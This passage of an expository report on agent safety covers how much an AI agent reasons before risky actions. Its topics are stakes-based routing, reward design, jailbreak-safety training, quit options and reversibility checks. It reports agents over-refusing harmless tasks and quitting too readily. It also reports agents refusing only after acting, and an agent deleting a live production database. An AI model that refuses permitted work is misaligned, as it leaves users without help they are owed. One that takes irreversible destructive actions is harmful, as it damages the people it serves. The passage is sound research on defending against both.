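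So the ranking still helps when the model stays the same, but this doesn't show that longer thinking would help. Larger thinking budgets had not consistently improved Claude's results on these bugs. An agent also can't make repeated attempts at deleting a live database.

*Conformal Thinking* (2026) controls the length of thinking itself by converting the user's acceptable risk of error into rules for stopping. One rule ends the reasoning when the model is confident enough, and another ends it when further reasoning looks unlikely to help. An operator could set a lower acceptable risk for a production database than for a scratch copy, and the model would then need higher confidence to stop under the first rule. If the second rule stops the reasoning on a dangerous step, the agent should ask a person instead of acting on a doubtful answer.

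A method like this needs test cases to set its thresholds, and strict limits on errors require many of them. Even if a model made no errors, it would take about 3,000 similar cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000. That result would apply only to the average over cases like those, and an unusual command could be much riskier.

### Cases where difficulty works better

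Routing by stakes works poorly when difficulty already shows where extra computation helps. On He and colleagues' set of 150 mathematics problems, for example, the premium level raised accuracy from 65% to 82%. When all errors were equally bad, routing by stakes produced 28% more loss than routing by difficulty. It still produced 6.5% more loss when the worst error was 10 times as bad as the mildest, but 3% less when it was 30 times as bad.

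The threshold of thirty does not hold in general. In a live test on a mixture of mathematics and financial questions, the declared cost of an error was $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Routing by difficulty cut the total loss by 33% compared with random routing, while routing by stakes cut it by 19%, even though the most expensive error cost 1,000 times as much as the least expensive. The test was a single run of 300 tasks, so a few $10 million failures could change the result. The stakes router also used the premium level less often (19% of the time, compared with 25%).

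The choice of router makes little difference when the premium model is no more accurate than the cheap one. On the financial questions in an earlier test, the premium model scored 64% and the cheap one 66%, and every routing method did about as well as chance.

The advantage can also shrink or disappear when too many tasks are labeled high severity. With the DeepSeek model's harsher labels for SWE-bench Lite, the improvement over random upgrades shrank to 4%. On a second set of 140 database bugs, DeepSeek rated most tasks high, and the improvement disappeared. Qwen rated 73 tasks in that set high, but the scheduler could upgrade only 35, so it had to choose among the 73 arbitrarily, and its loss was only 3% below that of random upgrades.

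Telling the scheduler where the software runs can change how it ranks tasks. He and colleagues compared the quarter of tasks it would upgrade for a hobby project with the quarter it would upgrade for a safety-critical control system. The two lists shared 36% of their tasks when DeepSeek judged severity and 52% when GPT-4o did. When the scheduler was told the setting, routing by stakes beat random routing by 6% to 11% in every combination of setting and judge. But the same judges also supplied the severity scores used to calculate the loss.

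### Asking for thought before an irreversible step

A scheduler that rates whole tasks can't account for one dangerous command in an otherwise routine run. A harness can respond during the run by adding a sentence to its latest message. To encourage thinking on a single turn, Anthropic suggests "Please think hard before responding."

Since the harness can't predict when the model will issue a dangerous command, it could hold any command that deletes data or moves money and return it to the model with a request to think hard about whether to run it. A simple list of commands would be enough to trigger this, so the extra thinking would not depend on the model detecting the danger.

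It would still depend on the wording. Anthropic warns that steering can be sensitive to the exact phrase, and advises developers to try a more direct one if the first fails. It also recommends comparing a sample of requests with and without the phrase, to see how often the model thinks and whether its answers improve. That is easy for common requests, but a phrase that works on nearly all of them could still fail on a rare kind of deletion that the sample didn't contain.

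Anthropic describes the effort level as a calibrated control and prefers it to prompting for reducing thinking. But on some models, raising the effort level for one step invalidates the prompt cache, so the service has to process the whole conversation again. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, input costs $5 per million tokens, and cached input costs a tenth of that, one change adds 45 cents. That is far less than the $250 that extra thinking was worth in the earlier deletion example, but 200 changes in one run could add $90. Asking for more thinking in a sentence at the end of the newest message leaves the cache intact.

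Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing such instructions in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a prompt that offered an optional safety check before each action, and a tool for refusing the task. On a benchmark that pairs malicious tasks with similar harmless ones, GPT-4o went from refusing 0% of the malicious tasks to refusing 92%, and GPT-5 from 0% to 91%. The models had no refusal tool before, which partly explains the zeros. They also began refusing harmless tasks, 19% of them for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

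The models now did more harm on average than before on the malicious tasks they didn't refuse. Agarwal and colleagues think these were mostly tasks the models hadn't recognised as harmful. A prompt to check for danger would similarly do little to help an agent that reads a live database's address and mistakes the database for a copy.

### Putting stakes into the reward

Training could make this kind of care a habit, so that it no longer depends on a phrase in the prompt. One possible reward multiplies the penalty for an error by a weight w that grows with the stakes:

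reward = −w × error − λ × length

Here error is 1 for a failed attempt and 0 for a successful one, length is in thousands of tokens, and λ is the price per thousand. Another possible reward keeps the penalty for errors the same and makes tokens cheaper as the stakes rise:

reward = −error − (λ / w) × length

Suppose λ is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, and a model fails a task 10% of the time after 200 tokens of thinking but only 5% of the time after 1,000. With w = 1, the short attempt scores higher under both rewards, averaging −0.12 against −0.15 for the long one. With w = 10, the long attempt scores higher under both. The reward that multiplies the error penalty by w averages −1.02 for the short attempt and −0.60 for the long one, while the reward that divides the token penalty by w averages −0.102 and −0.060. The second reward is always the first divided by w, so on any single task the same length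 of thinking is best under both.

GRPO can undo both of them if it divides by the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a multiplier shared by every attempt at a task also scales the standard deviation, so it cancels out. In the earlier example of eight successful attempts, four short and four long, the advantages stay at +1 and −1 under either reward, whatever the value of w.

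Without the division, the rewards keep their scale, and the two formulas behave differently when every attempt succeeds. With w = 10, the lower token penalty reduces the pressure towards short answers to a tenth, while the error-weighted reward leaves it unchanged.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, which has a different purpose, keeps the division and multiplies the advantages afterwards. Weighting by stakes in the same way could backfire. On an easy but dangerous task where every attempt succeeds, a weight of 10 would push the model ten times as hard towards brevity.

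### When no attempt goes wrong

Weighting errors has no effect if none occur in training. If the deletion that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts appears in 50 training groups of eight, there is a 67% chance that all 400 attempts succeed. The error term is then zero however large w is, and the model learns only to be brief. Lowering the penalty on tokens reduces the pressure to be brief, but it gives the model no evidence that thinking longer would help.

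Some failures are far rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. With groups of eight, drawing 10,000 samples for a single query takes 1,250 groups.

Importance sampling can make rare failures more common in training. A second model, more prone to the failure, produces the attempts, and each attempt is weighted by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the second. Suppose the second model botches the deletion once in 10 attempts instead of once in 1,000. About 57% of groups of eight would then contain an error, and each error would count for a hundredth as much. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a way to train the second model and so train the original more on rare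 failures. It is hard to find a second model that fails in the same ways as the original, especially for accidents nobody has seen yet.

Developers can also write the dangerous cases themselves, so that a model can learn from dangerous mistakes without making them. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) describes a method for training models to interpret air traffic instructions from labelled examples. The method gives more weight to altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways than to frequencies or speeds, and almost three times as much weight to an example labelled "extreme" as to one that contains no error. But when the task is to judge risk, the explanation gets the lowest weight, a quarter of that given to the risk level, so the method does little to encourage careful reasoning.

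Another way around the problem is to use a judge that assesses how an agent worked as well as how the task turned out. In the training method that Agarwal and colleagues developed, a language model compares pairs of attempts at the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Even when both attempts turn out well, the judge can pick the one whose answer was based on what the tools reported. An agent trained this way could learn to look up an address before deleting anything, even if no deletion in training ever went wrong. The agent would also learn the judge's biases, including a measurable tendency to favour an attempt because of its position in the prompt.

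### Training for safety and length together

A model can be trained with both a safety reward and a length target. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) further trained L1-Exact, the model that thinks for a requested number of tokens, on safety prompts, each with a random target of up to 4,000 tokens. The reward combined a safety score from Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content, with a penalty for missing the target. The trained models gave safer answers to 60 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Safety improved as the requested length increased from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

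Llama Guard also scored the final test, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that classifier accepts. The prompts tested whether the model refused requests, not what actions it took. As with L1-Exact, someone other than the model has to recognise when a task needs more thinking and ask for it.

*RAPO* trains a model to choose how much safety reasoning to do. A judge gives +1 if the amount suits the prompt, 0 if it is too little or too much, and −1 if there is none. On a set of jailbreak prompts, this training cut the success rate of attacks on a small DeepSeek model from 69% to 6%. Training on the final responses alone cut it to 43%. But the judge rates the prompt's complexity, which is in effect another measure of difficulty, rather than its potential harm. A plain request for help building a bomb gets the lowest level, while a multi-step coding task gets the highest even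 if it is harmless. The same reward could follow stakes if the judge rated how much harm the next action might do, though nobody has reported trying this.

Agarwal and colleagues come closer to the problem of an agent deciding how much to think at each step. Before any tool call, their agent may write a separate safety check for things such as irreversible effects and changes to permissions. The reward combines the judge's preferences with a score for correct formatting, minus a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. The table shows the average tokens per turn, counting the safety check together with the agent's other reasoning.

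| Model | Harmless tasks, before training | Harmless tasks, after | Malicious tasks, before | Malicious tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 98 | 53 | 118 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 741 | 181 | 681 | 187 |
| Phi-4 | 142 | 99 | 142 | 107 |

After training, every model reasoned longer on malicious tasks than on harmless ones, but by at most 20 tokens. The training changed the content of Phi-4's reasoning more than its length. Its safety checks shrank from 37 tokens to 11 on harmless tasks and grew from 57 to 81 on malicious ones. Its refusal rate on malicious tasks still fell, from 94% to 88%. It had also been refusing far too many harmless tasks, and those refusals fell by more than half.

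A separate safety check seems to help Qwen2.5-7B refuse malicious tasks. A version trained without the check refused 59% of them, compared with 87% for the version trained with it. Repeated training runs of the full method gave refusal rates between 75% and 94%, so the gap is probably not chance. But these figures don't measure whether the agents would also check more carefully before an ordinary deletion.

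### An option to quit

An agent may not need to think longer if it can easily stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this with 12 models in 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user's instructions were innocent but left out something important. One prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. Another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, unless it could first find out more by safe means.

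Safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by an average of 0.17 with the simple offer and 0.40 with the detailed instruction. In one example, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent noticed the ambiguity with the simple offer but sent the money anyway, while with the detailed instruction it stopped and asked.

The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Qwen3-32B ran both with and without thinking, which allows a direct comparison:

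| Qwen3-32B | No option to quit | Detailed instruction to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| With thinking | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Thinking and the instruction each made the model safer, and it was safest with both. The differences are small and come from one model, so they are only suggestive.

Helpfulness fell by just 0.03 on average, but this probably understates the downside of quitting. Every task had a gap in its instructions, and the simulation was designed to make mistakes likely, so stopping was often the right choice. An agent that quit this readily on ordinary work would be much more annoying. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that asking the user a question would often be better than quitting.

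### Checks outside the agent

An option to quit helps only if the agent uses it in time, and Liu and colleagues found that some agents refused only after acting. A check in the surrounding software can stop a command whatever the agent has concluded. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a check that sets one budget for the whole run, covering the risk of rare, severe outcomes. If the estimated risk of the next step exceeds what remains of the budget, the software rejects the step, returns to the state before it and has the agent choose a different action. If the risk estimate is good, the agent does extra work at the risky steps without having to recognise them.

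*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a narrower check for customer-service agents, based on whether an action can be undone. People first write a catalogue that lists, for each tool, which other tools could reverse its effects. An action with an exact reversal scores up to 1, one that can be reversed only at a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.8. The check makes no calls to a language model, so its verdict doesn't depend on a model's reasoning.

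Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, and measured how well the agents completed them. POLAR improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and type of work. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models did worse. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted, and gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

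Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. A stripped-down version that blocked almost every action that changed a booking improved Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue in the same tests. Simply stopping a weak agent from changing things seems to help about as much as the full catalogue does. The scores also measure completed tasks, not avoided harm, and nobody labelled which blocked actions would have been harmful.

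For retail, asking a person to confirm an irreversible action would be better than blocking it. POLAR has a setting for this, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable results for it.

A catalogue also has to match the services the agent uses. Before Railway added its 48-hour undo period, a correct entry for deleting a storage volume would have scored 0, and POLAR would have blocked the call however briefly the agent had thought. But the PocketOS agent sent its command directly to Railway instead of using a tool called "delete volume". A catalogue of named tools can't show whether a command run through a general tool is reversible. The check would have to examine the command and account for what Railway does with it.
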